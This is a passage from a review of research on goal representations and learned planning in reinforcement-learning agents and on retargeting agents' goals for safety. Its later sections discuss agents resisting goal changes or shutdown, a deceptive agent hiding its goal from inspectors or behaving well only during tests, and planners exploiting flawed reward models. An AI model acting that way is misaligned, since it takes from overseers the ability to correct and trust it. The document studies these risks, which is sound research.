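Probes suggested that the network identifies its target before it computes which way to move. They predicted the next target with 97% accuracy from the second layer and 99% from a later convolutional layer. Accuracy for the direction of movement was 43% and 64% at the same layers, and peaked at 67% closer to the output. The gain from 64% to 67% is weak evidence for a separate navigation stage. The target probes may show only that the network recognizes which keys remain, since in this game the remaining keys determine the next target.

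Many of the edits pushed the network into unnatural states, and most successful edits to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The experiment with the blocked-off arms set channels to zero, which is within the normal range, so it is the best evidence that the network itself uses these signals. Most results come from one saved version of one network, and the details of individual channels changed gradually over training.

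Of the four studies, this one comes closest to finding a goal slot, because setting one number changes which kind of object a capable agent seeks. But the slot has few settings, the experimenter has to find each by trial and error, and one of the four familiar objects was hard to select. A goal-conditioned policy for the same objects would have been trained to fetch each of them on request.

### Transplanting weights in Craftax

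*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* looked for a goal representation in an agent with many more things to do. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, where it earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and defeating monsters. The idea came from a proposal to find the search process inside a trained agent and redirect it toward a new goal.

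The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but no more so than probes trained on the raw observation. In Craftax, what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the next sensible task obvious. Editing activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researchers tested only linear probes for a few candidate goals, so the result does not rule out another form of goal representation.

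The researchers then tried changing the weights, in three steps:

1. They trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a single task as the only source of reward, such as killing cows or making torches. A penalty kept changes to the weights small.
2. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. They copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured its return under the new reward.

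Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) from the retrained agent into the original was enough for the original to match it. Retraining on the same task with different episodes changed many of the same weights, and the weights changed for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons. When the researchers copied in the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

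The transplanted weights come from training on the new reward, and each new goal requires another 50 million steps, so this isn't a goal swap, even though it looks modular. The penalty may also have concentrated the changes in a few weights, in which case the small number partly reflects the method. A handful of weights can also have a large effect on behaviour without representing a goal, for example by making the agent more likely to attack when a cow is next to it.

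The researchers favour an explanation of this sort. They conclude that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which retraining strengthens or weakens, and no general long-range reasoning that an experimenter could direct at other goals. The agent had already earned rewards for 10 of the 12 tasks in ordinary training. The other two, placing stone on water and on lava, had earned no reward but are useful for getting around. The study therefore did not test goals far from the agent's existing behaviour. Horde was similarly limited, since its user could choose only goals that already had a demon, although switching between demons required no transplant.

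### Preferences that fit a list of scores

Brown and Young tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had not appeared in training. The agents are relevant here because choices that fit one score per object might come from a stored list of values, though Brown and Young did not edit the agents' internals.

The model behind the scores assumes that:

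P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second and the second over the third 73% of the time each, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The 89.7% accuracy on held-out pairs excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including many that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

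The scores depended more on shape than on colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze's walls, had the weakest. The first stage of training also affected what agents learned in the second. When both objects were red, the second stage mainly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it would have without the first stage. Brown and Young found these effects in agents that had trained without the unrewarded object.

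They then predicted each agent's preferences from its training history, using a model that gives every colour and shape a value and updates them at each stage. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage. When they left out episodes that reached neither object, these figures fell to 79% and 72%.

Values attached to colours and shapes resemble the weight vector of an agent with successor features, but a user can set that agent's weights directly. Brown and Young inferred the values from behaviour, and the network need not contain them anywhere. A network with separate detectors for crosses and for red, each pulling the agent towards whatever it detects, could produce the same scores. Brown and Young changed an agent's preferences only by training it again, and the old preferences partly survived.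 Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same kind of network.

### What varied during training

The editable parts of these networks correspond to things that varied in training. Mini and colleagues could edit a representation of the cheese's position, which changed from maze to maze, but they found nothing that controlled the kind of object to seek, which never changed. In Heist, the next target changed as the game progressed, and the constant that redirects the agent seems to act on the network's record of that progress. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits the same pattern, since edits to a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban changed its planned route to a fixed goal.

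Training on varied targets may not be enough to make a network represent its goal separately. The Craftax agent pursued many targets, but its surroundings and inventory usually determined which came next, so it had little need to store the target separately. A goal-conditioned policy is given different goals in the same surroundings, so it has to use its goal input.

This explanation is a conjecture based on a few small networks that differ in many other ways. A direct test would train identical networks on Heist, some with the usual fixed order of keys and others with an order that changes between episodes and is signalled only at the start, so that the agent has to remember it. If the conjecture is right, the second group should develop a representation of the target that an experimenter can set to any of the four objects, while the first group should again be hard to send to the gem.

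## Planning in networks trained without a planner

An engineered planner has a search procedure that works for whatever reward function the user supplies. A network trained for a single goal might learn such a search too, even if it has no general goal slot. Someone who found the search could try to redirect it to a new goal. The world-model theorem leaves open whether single-goal networks learn such a search. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban and chess.

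### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area with walls. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, a reward of 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

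Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network in 2019. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one time step to the next. In the version described here, the memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the Sokoban board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in search procedure, yet it rivals MuZero at Sokoban.

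In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues tested whether a network trained without a planner plans. They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. Their network solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen in training.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

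The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The probes were scored by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases found. A perfect probe scores 1. Probes of the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions, while probes given only the square's visible contents scored 0 to 0.31.

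That comparison favors the network, because a single square's contents are a poor guide to what will happen there. Giving the probes on visible contents the eight surrounding squares as well raised their scores to only about 0.4, so the network had computed much of the information itself. Probes for the agent's own route scored 0.82 to 0.83 in the second layer. Probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of future pushes rather than a timed list of moves.

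Decoding this map at every tick showed how plans form. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor that would have trapped the agent, then replaced this with a longer route. In others, it assigned two boxes to one target and later rerouted one of them. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, but the examples are selected and come from levels built to make plans easy to see.

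Experiments with extra thinking time give more systematic evidence. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 additional ticks. They also built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent still needs to enter. The agent normally solved none of these levels, but it solved most of them when given enough time to think.

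### Which edits change what the agent does

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' patterns to the network's memory, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Route edited | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Random patterns |
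|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

Similar edits also let the agent solve some of the blocked-corridor levels without extra thinking time.

A harder test comes from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained their own DRC network and edited single steps of its plans in difficult standard levels. They also tried to change which box it would move next and which target it would fill next:

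| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box directions, an edit counts as successful in the best case if the agent followed any of the three alternative directions without getting a box stuck. The average is lower partly because the edits often failed to make the agent push a box where it would make the level unsolvable.

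Only editing the box directions strongly affected behaviour. The next-box probe predicted better than the agent-direction probe, but edits based on it affected behaviour even less. The next-target result matters most for changing goals. If the network first chose a target and then searched for a route to it, editing that choice should redirect the search, but it rarely did. The network may still store a choice of target, since the edits changed only one square and left contradictory information elsewhere.

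In the same study, the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. The agent appears to have learned to circle to gain time to plan.

### How the network extends and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism in the network's weights and found that individual channels store the planned moves, which made probes unnecessary. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of routes. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

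Routes develop through four processes:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets raise the values next to them, which starts a route at each end.
2. Other small filters extend a route by one square. One set works forwards from boxes and another works backwards from targets. Filters for turns are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls produce negative values. The extension filters carry these back along a route that has reached a dead end, which weakens it and lets another branch grow.
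4. Where two routes need different pushes from the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one remains.

Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with nothing in between. The agent must push the box right three times, first off its starting square and then off each of the next two. The first process marks the starting square and the square just left of the target. One extension from either of these marks the square between them.

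The extension filters contain part of a transition model, because they encode where a push sends a box. The negative values add the rule that walls stop boxes. To test the pruning, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive in one large level, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

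Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. It changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels. The rate for agent channels is lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and filters.

### Does this count as search?

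In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no stored value for each plan. The 2025 paper found that rival routes do exist at the same time and compete, though on an unusual basis.

The 2025 paper examined this by loading two partial routes for one box into the network's memory. One would be 13 squares long when complete and the other 7, and each was two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares instead of two, the network kept the shorter one. An agent that compared routes by the training reward would have chosen the shorter one both times, since every step reduces the reward. The network favours routes that connect early and strongly.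 In ordinary levels these are usually the short ones, so the rule works well there.

The paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label partly fits, because the network builds routes towards an outcome and discards those that fail. But it favours short routes because of how the routes grow, and nothing in the mechanism resembles a separate function that scores outcomes. The network may therefore have no equivalent of the scoring function that a designer can replace in a planner such as PlaNet.

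### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from a much larger network, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine combines this network with an external search, but the paper studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The experiments used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not.

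In each puzzle, the researchers changed a small detail of the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land should affect its choice of first move. Copying that square's activations in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, copying the most influential other square lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

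The team also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero reduced the probability of the correct move from, for example, 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could predict the player's following move with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker signs to the seventh, counting both players' moves. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had considered both.

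Leela's network is a less clean example of planning without a planner than the DRC. It has no built-in search procedure, but it is trained to predict how often an external tree search tried each move, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

Sandmann and colleagues also show that look-ahead does not always determine the move. They decoded the move that each layer would have chosen and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. The correct move was usually forcing and often sacrificed a piece, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When they adjusted the activations to counter the late layers' preference for safe play, the network chose the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

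Even if a learned search could be given a new goal, habits the network learned for the old goal could still override the search's result.

### Could the Sokoban search serve another goal?

The Sokoban network can redirect its search to new places. Targets are in different positions in every level, and the network builds routes from wherever it detects a target. Bush and colleagues found that it also formed sensible plans with five or six boxes, when walls appeared or vanished during a level, and even when the agent was missing from the board. Its knowledge of how boxes move is therefore fairly general.

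Moving a target leaves the goal of putting boxes on targets unchanged. Making the network detect a target on an empty square might only give it a false belief, as with the cheese edits in the maze network.

Suppose a similar network has learned to fetch the apple in the three-exit maze by extending routes back from the apple, which is placed at a random exit each time. If the apple moved to a new exit, the network would go there. It might also fetch water, if an experimenter made the water start a route in the same way. "Both equally" is harder because the exits are worth 1, 1 and 1.6 and are equally far away, so a search that favours the first complete route won't reliably pick the best one. The experimenter could strengthen the signal at the bottom exit, but then the experimenter, rather than the network, would have compared the exits.

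Sokoban is a poor test of whether a learned search has this limit, because its reward never changes and the places that matter are always visible on the board. A general planner and a specialized route-finder for boxes would behave alike in almost every level. In preliminary work on the game Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues found that a DRC network's planned paths often led to a power pill or, when ghosts were edible, to a ghost. These targets are more varied, but the state of the game still determines them, as it did in Heist.

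### A test for a reusable search

None of these studies tested whether a learned search could be used for a different kind of goal. A suitable experiment would add blue markers to every Sokoban level but give them no effect on the reward. After ordinary training, the researchers would freeze the network's parameters and run two tests.

The first would swap the network's internal signals for targets and blue markers at every step. Because the swap applies to a kind of object rather than a location, it should still work when the markers move. If the agent then puts boxes on blue markers about as reliably as it used to put them on targets, the search can use a new kind of destination.

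The second would use a reward that requires comparing outcomes, such as markers with different values and too few boxes to cover them all. A small added network would convert this reward into signals that start or suppress routes. It should receive only a square and its immediate neighbours as input, so that it cannot do the planning itself. Adding the same network to an untrained DRC would show how much the learned search contributes, and a conventional planner with the true rules would show the best achievable score.

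Both tests should include levels where the obvious first push is a mistake, since the network could solve the others with simple habits. The researchers should also check whether extra thinking time improves performance on the new goal. If it does, the network is probably using its search for that goal too.

Given the known mechanism, the Sokoban network might pass the first test but would probably fail the second. Training other networks on several kinds of reward and testing them on a new kind would show whether varied goals produce a more general search.

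## Retargetability as a safety tool and as a hazard

Retargetability is how easily someone can turn an agent's existing skill to a goal of their choosing. Some alignment researchers hope for it because a technique that could point a trained network's search at a new kind of goal could also let a developer correct a bad one. The same technique would help people with harmful aims just as much.

### What a visible goal slot offers

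A separate goal input lets developers read the goal they gave an agent, change it after training and test the agent under many goals before relying on it. The CoinRun agent had no such input, so Langosco and colleagues found its mistake by moving the coin. With one, they could also have kept the level fixed, given the agent a different goal and checked whether its behavior changed.

Some goal slots are easier to read than others. Weights of (1, 0) on apples and water clearly reward only apples, but the z of a forward-backward agent is a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret directly. An inspector who has the backward network can still take the dot product of z with B(s) for many states, which roughly recovers the part of the reward that the network can represent.

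An agent's goal slot shows only what someone requested, which may not be what the agent learned to pursue. Changing the slot may also not be enough to redirect a planner that keeps a value function from its old goal.

### Retargeting a learned search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposes a method for networks that weren't designed with a separate slot for the goal. His proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", relies on two assumptions.

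The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds studying the same world tend to form the same concepts. A capable AI would then have its own concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network that can work towards different goals.

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) illustrates natural abstraction with a gas. Collisions quickly wipe out any useful information about individual molecules. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy, number of molecules and volume, then help to predict what the gas will do. A human and an alien would therefore have reason to use the same quantities.

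Given both assumptions, the method has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find its search process.
3. Make the search pursue that concept, by rewiring the network or setting the search's input directly.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network pursues something other than the objective its designers trained it on, but the designers would still face the outer alignment problem of choosing an objective that is good to pursue.

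Wentworth lists several difficulties. Developers would probably have to compose the target from the network's concepts, because no single concept would match it. They would also need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, because the network could otherwise become dangerous before they retargeted it. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

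Evidence from small networks so far only weakly supports the second assumption, though larger networks may differ. The Sokoban network builds routes towards targets, but editing its next target rarely redirected it.

Retargeting was still Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025, with natural abstraction as the main bottleneck. A commenter on *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that forms them. The example of a gas's energy does not answer this objection, because the energy is a property of the gas. A target such as "what the user intends" may be easier to find than "human values", as Wentworth guessed in 2022.

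### Do the heuristics fit the new goal?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, disputed the second assumption. Shah thinks that the AI systems that matter will probably not contain a retargetable search, partly because search is inefficient. An AI that can perform 10¹⁵ operations might compare ten plans, or a million, but not 10¹⁰⁰, so most of its skill would lie in the heuristics that propose the plans. If those heuristics suit only the old goal, an AI given a new goal will choose the best of a set of plans proposed for the old one.

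The two then discussed A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. This estimate is called the heuristic. Suppose an agent at the centre of the three-exit maze is looking for water, but its heuristic still estimates the distance to the apple. The left corridor scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the right corridor 1 + 3 = 4, so A* explores the left corridor first. It soon tries the other corridors and finds the water. In a problem with too many routes to check, it might run out of time before leaving the wrong region.

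Wentworth replied that an AI can generate heuristics for new goals by relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, for example, an agent can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination as an estimate of the path length. Other heuristics depend on the environment and serve many goals.

Shah then described two designs. In one, the whole AI is a single search for one fixed goal, and training would fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the AI uses a search routine for many different subgoals. This keeps the routine general, but another part of the AI chooses the subgoals, so it is less clear where a developer should insert the new goal. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. The developer would change only the "outermost call", the search for the overall goal, and that search would still set its own subgoals.

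Shah accepted that a trained AI could have this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a system. But Shah expected real systems to depend mainly on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

They also disagreed about how retargetable people are. Wentworth gave the example of someone whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth inferred that people must have a search that accepts new goals, but conceded that they mostly act without using it. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget a person's search, even with the ability to read and edit the brain.

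Another commenter pointed to the chess engine Stockfish. A programmer could make its search maximize the number of pawns instead of winning, but its methods for judging who is likely to win would no longer help. The loss of efficiency matters most if the retargeted AI has to compete with others that kept their original goals. Otherwise, it could be slower and still be useful.

Experiments with designed agents partly support both sides. Plan2Explore could reuse its world model for new rewards, as Wentworth would hope, but it had to train a new policy for each one, which fits Shah's concern.

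### Objectives set by the designer

Yann LeCun wants to build agents around explicit objectives. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes the basic method as specifying a target state and using a world model to search for actions that lead to it. This method generalizes DINO-WM's image-goal planning.

LeCun's lecture *World Models* (2026) adds guardrail objectives. The planner minimizes:

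Total cost = task cost of the final state + sum of guardrail costs along the way

The guardrails stay in place when the user changes the task. The Decoder's article *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of LeCun's examples of guardrails, including empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over.

Suppose someone is standing in the right corridor of the three-exit maze, and the planner's reward is "water only". Going right is worth 0.9 and going down is worth 0.72. If the guardrail subtracts more than 0.18 for walking into a person, the planner goes down. With a smaller penalty, it still goes right. Such a guardrail therefore protects people only if the penalty is larger than any task reward the agent could gain by walking into them. A strict ban would avoid this trade-off, but it would still depend on the world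 model predicting the collision.

In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun argues that agents need to predict the consequences of their actions and that acting without doing so might be dangerous. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning". AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, lists "controllable and safe" among its aims. These are goals for future systems. The lecture presents planning results but no test of a guardrail.

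Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, criticizes an earlier and more detailed version of the design. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* gives the agent an "intrinsic cost" module that measures its discomfort, and a trainable critic that predicts future discomfort. The designer fixes the intrinsic cost module permanently. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a separate configurator prepares the other modules, including the cost, for each task.

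Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what to put in this module. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to keep people from interrupting its recharging. Removing those drives would not be enough, because an agent that badly wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to stay switched on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

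LeCun's paper also suggests social drives, such as finding people's joy rewarding. Byrnes imagines developers building such a drive by asking people to rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, then training a network to predict the ratings. An agent could get excellent scores from the network by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin so that they praised it continually. It could also make films with strange textures that happen to score highly.

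The rating network and the critic would have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training. A planner would exploit their errors, just as it exploits errors in a world model. Freezing the module prevents training from corrupting the goal, but it also preserves any mistakes already in it.

LeCun's paper describes these social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might address the problems.

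### Changing the value of a concept

Byrnes's own version of retargeting also starts from an agent that plans with a learned world model. The agent has a value function that scores its thoughts, including its plans. As a rough approximation, the score is a weighted sum:

Value of a thought ≈ sum of (weight × value) over the concepts in it

In Byrnes's proposal, developers would wait until the agent had learned a concept such as human flourishing, find it in the world model and set its value very high. The agent would then favor plans that involved human flourishing. Unlike Wentworth's proposal, this one does not depend on training to create a search, because the developers build one themselves. But they still have to find the right concept.

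If developers set every value except human flourishing to zero, the agent has no direct reason to recharge its battery and would have to work out each time how recharging contributes to human flourishing. Developers could instead let the old values fade while the agent learns new ones for useful steps, but the agent might then come to value those steps for their own sake.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) describes this plan as one of two that seem more specific and practical than the rest, but warns that plenty could go wrong. Byrnes has become more pessimistic, and writes in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that the plan has severe issues that may or may not be solvable. One is that an agent that keeps learning may change the concept, and so change what the goal means.

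### Choosing the goal and checking that it is the real one

None of these proposals supplies a goal that would be safe for a very capable agent. Byrnes expects future developers to have a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and not know what to put in it. Today developers can try a reward, switch the agent off if it misbehaves and try another. Byrnes expects this trial and error to fail, perhaps catastrophically, once agents are capable enough.

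A separate goal would let people correct an agent only while they controlled that goal. An agent that knew developers planned to replace its goal might try to stop them, because the change would make its current goal harder to achieve. The ability to change a goal is therefore most useful early, while the agent cannot prevent the change.

If developers had to find the goal inside a learned search, a deceptive agent might also have learned to disguise it. Inspecting the network throughout training might let them find the goal before the agent could hide it, but this would be expensive and would require tools that the agent could not fool. A designed goal slot is easy to find, but the learned parts of the agent could follow the goal in it during tests and not afterwards.

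### Whoever controls the slot controls the skill

A goal input that accepts a corrected goal will also accept a harmful one unless something outside the input prevents it. The risk depends on what the agent can do, which goals it accepts and who has access to it.

The difference between designs is largest when a developer releases the trained parameters. A user can redirect a forward-backward agent with only a reward function, some recorded states and a few seconds of computing. Redirecting an agent without a goal slot, such as the Craftax agent, would require further training, which takes a training environment, a suitable reward and some expertise.

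Having to retrain an agent to change its goal is an obstacle to misuse but not a reliable safeguard. Retraining becomes easier as computing gets cheaper, and someone may need to do it only once before sharing the result. If the agent has a separate goal input, each further goal takes almost no extra work, which would particularly help someone who wants to try many.

There is little public evidence about misuse of this kind, and the studies of forward-backward agents and reward-taking planners report no cases. Most of these agents work only in games, simulations or laboratories, where people have little to gain from misusing them, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about more capable systems. The intended uses are much wider, and LeCun's lecture lists defence, healthcare and manufacturing among the industries that AMI Labs could serve.

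As a safeguard, a developer might restrict the goals an agent accepts, either by allowing only a list of tasks or by checking each reward function before the agent uses it. Such checks can miss a harmful goal that has an innocent description. In the three-exit maze, a filter that rejects rewards for apples might still accept a reward for reaching the left exit, even though it produces the same behaviour. A better check would simulate what the agent would do, but it would depend on how accurate the simulation is.

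People can also combine permitted goals, which is how Dreamer 4 was led to diamonds. A user might reach a forbidden result the same way, through steps that look harmless. Restricting the goals also limits legitimate uses, including corrections. If every permitted goal turns out to be slightly wrong, the developer has to retrain the agent.

The other option is to control access by keeping the parameters private and offering the agent as a service. The provider can then check requests, keep records and withdraw access. A filter in released software gives much weaker protection because users can remove it, and they could do the same to LeCun's permanently fixed cost module. Access control gives up some of the safety benefits, since outside researchers can test only the goals the provider allows and may not be able to inspect the network. It also concentrates control in the provider and anyone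 who steals the parameters.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

A retargetable agent might also be dangerous when nobody intends harm. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a theorem about this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

A parameter θ, such as a reward function, determines how likely a decision-maker is to bring about each of two sets of outcomes, A and B. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if a single way of reshuffling θ turns every value of θ that favours A into one that favours B.

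Their main theorem covers cases with n such reshufflings. If the reshufflings always produce different parameters, and the decision-maker accepts all of those parameters, then at least n times as many reorderings of any θ favour B as favour A.

Suppose a left door leads to an exit with an apple, and a right door leads to two exits, one with water and one with a mixture of both. All three exits are equally far away. An agent assigns them values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order and goes to its favourite:

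| Apple exit | Water exit | Mixed exit | Door chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The agent goes right in two thirds of the orderings. Swapping the apple's value with the water's turns both "left" rows into "right" rows. Swapping the apple's value with the mixture's turns them into the other two "right" rows, so n is 2. Any three different values would give the same result.

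The agent does not have to be optimal. If it reaches its favourite exit 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, it is still more likely to go right than left in four of the six rows. If the figures are 40% and 30%, it is more likely to go right in all six. An agent that always goes left, whatever its values, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Going right keeps two outcomes available instead of one. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man, where the agent can die immediately by running into a ghost or stay alive and reach one of several fruits. Most reorderings favour staying alive because more outcomes require it. If the left door meant being switched off, most reorderings would favour staying on. They define an agent as seeking power when it moves to states from which it could do well under a wide range of reward functions.

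The decision-maker in the theorem can be an agent with a goal slot or a whole training process whose parameter is the reward. The theorem therefore also covers an agent without a goal slot if its developers could have used the same process to train it for other goals.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms to collect treasure. An early method, DQN, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the item rewards they consider. A method that can explore three more rooms could learn to fetch a sword from one of them when the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, so swapping those two rewards changes whether it leaves. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power over the world.

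### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The theorem counts reorderings but does not give the probability that an agent will have each goal. "Two thirds of reorderings" means "two thirds of agents" only if every ordering is equally likely. For example, if nine in ten users ask for the goal that ranks the apple exit first, the agent goes left nine times in ten.

The set of goals the agent accepts also matters. Suppose the agent uses successor features, the mixed exit again holds 0.8 apple and 0.8 water, and the user can set only non-negative weights on apples and water. With weights of (1, 0), the exits are worth 1, 0 and 0.8. The only other possible ordering of these three values comes from weights of (0, 1) and sends the agent right, so the count is one to one instead of two to one.

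If the weights add up to 1 and every split is equally likely, the agent goes left only when the weight on apples is above 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. The probability of going right is therefore 67%, 50% or 80% for the same doors, depending on how one counts.

The result also depends on whether goals concern actions or outcomes. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the agent's goal is a preference among moves, four of the five possible favourites lead to death. If its goal concerns where it ends up, most reorderings of its preferences favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but less useful in practice.

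The main criticism is that trained goals do not come from random reshuffling. Designers choose rewards for particular jobs and reject agents that behave badly, and networks learn some goals more easily than others. Brown and Young's agents, for example, gave more weight to shape than to colour. Most of the reward functions in the count assign an arbitrary value to every outcome, and few people would request them.

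Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their simplest definition ignores which parameters are plausible, and that training does not necessarily produce an agent that optimizes its reward. They also say that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power.

The criticism makes the theorem less useful as a forecast, but it does not show that the goals people choose are safe. In Byrnes's solar-cell example, staying switched on helps with the specific task, so the example does not depend on goals being random. It does assume that the agent can foresee being switched off and has some way to prevent it.

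Agents whose goals can be swapped make this partly testable. Researchers could collect goals users request, give each one to the same agent in a simulation, and count how often it avoids being switched off or acquires resources the task does not need. The results would apply only to that agent and simulation, but they would rest on a sample of real goals rather than an assumption about how goals are distributed.
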